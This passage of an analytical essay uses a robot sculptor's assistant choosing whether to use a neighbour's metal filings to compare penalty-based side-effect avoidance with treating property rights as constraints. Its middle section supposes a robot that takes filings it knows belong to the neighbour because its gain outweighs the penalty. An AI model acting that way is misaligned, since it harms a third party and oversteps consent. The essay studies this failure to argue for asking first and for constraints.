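- leaving them alone: 0

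Asking is better than using the filings when 0.8 − p is greater than 1 − 10p, that is, when p is above about 2.2%. It is better than leaving them alone when p is below 80%. At 5%, for example, asking is worth 0.75 and using the filings is worth 0.5. If the robot couldn't ask, it should use them when p is up to 10%, so being able to ask makes it considerably more careful.

A question can also cover more than one heap. If the neighbour gives one answer for 40 similar heaps, asking costs 0.005 per heap, and the lower threshold falls to about 0.06%. But the robot has to be right that the heaps are alike in the way that matters to her. A robot that sorts metal by colour might mistake filings of a rare alloy for ordinary ones.

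### Are rights prices?

This calculation adds the neighbour's loss to the sculptor's gain, as if the same person had both. Suppose the gain is G instead of 1. Asking then beats using the filings only when

p > 0.2 ÷ (10 − G).

The threshold is 4% if G is 5 and 20% if G is 9. Once G reaches 9.8, the robot never does better by asking. If G is 20, it takes filings it knows are hers and counts this as a net gain of 10, none of which goes to her.

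Many people would object that accepting a penalty doesn't entitle anyone to ignore a right. Nozick, who asked about the tomato juice, argued in the same book that rights are side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. Engineers can build agents that maximise reward within fixed constraints. Turner and colleagues mention a large literature on such agents, but they don't assume that a designer can specify all the relevant constraints.

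Krakovna and colleagues argue against constraints as a general defence against side effects, because an agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. They prefer a penalty large enough to protect a vase but small enough to allow the omelette. A property constraint is narrower, and it allows the omelette if the person who ordered it owns the eggs. If the eggs are the neighbour's, the agent must ask her before breaking them, whereas the penalty would let it break them without asking.

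In the filings case, accepting the objection puts known property off limits without consent, however large G is. It also makes a large gain a reason to ask. If G is 20 and the neighbour would sell for 15, asking is worth 20 − 15 − 0.2 = 4.8 even when the filings are certainly hers, so the 80% limit disappears. With the original gain of 1, the limit remains because the sculptor couldn't offer her enough.

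The third change is that the designer has to set a limit on p, say 1%, above which the robot may not act without asking. If any chance of taking her property were forbidden, the robot could never pick anything up, because p is never exactly zero. With a 1% limit, the robot asks about filings with a p of 1.5%, which the earlier calculation would have let it use. The limit stays at 1% when the gain rises, but treating ownership as a constraint doesn't determine what the limit should be. The risk also accumulates with repeated use. A robot that uses 300 heaps in a year, each with an independent 1% chance of being hers, has a 95% chance of taking her property at least once. Keeping the risk for the whole year to 1% would require a limit of about 0.003% per heap.

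Treating rights as constraints also makes it more important to decide what counts as taking. If a single filing from the neighbour's bronze sticks to the robot's wheel, a robot that works with prices would treat the loss as negligible and carry on, but under a strict constraint the robot has taken her bronze without consent. It would need something like the Oregon court's exception for trifles, in units that she would accept.
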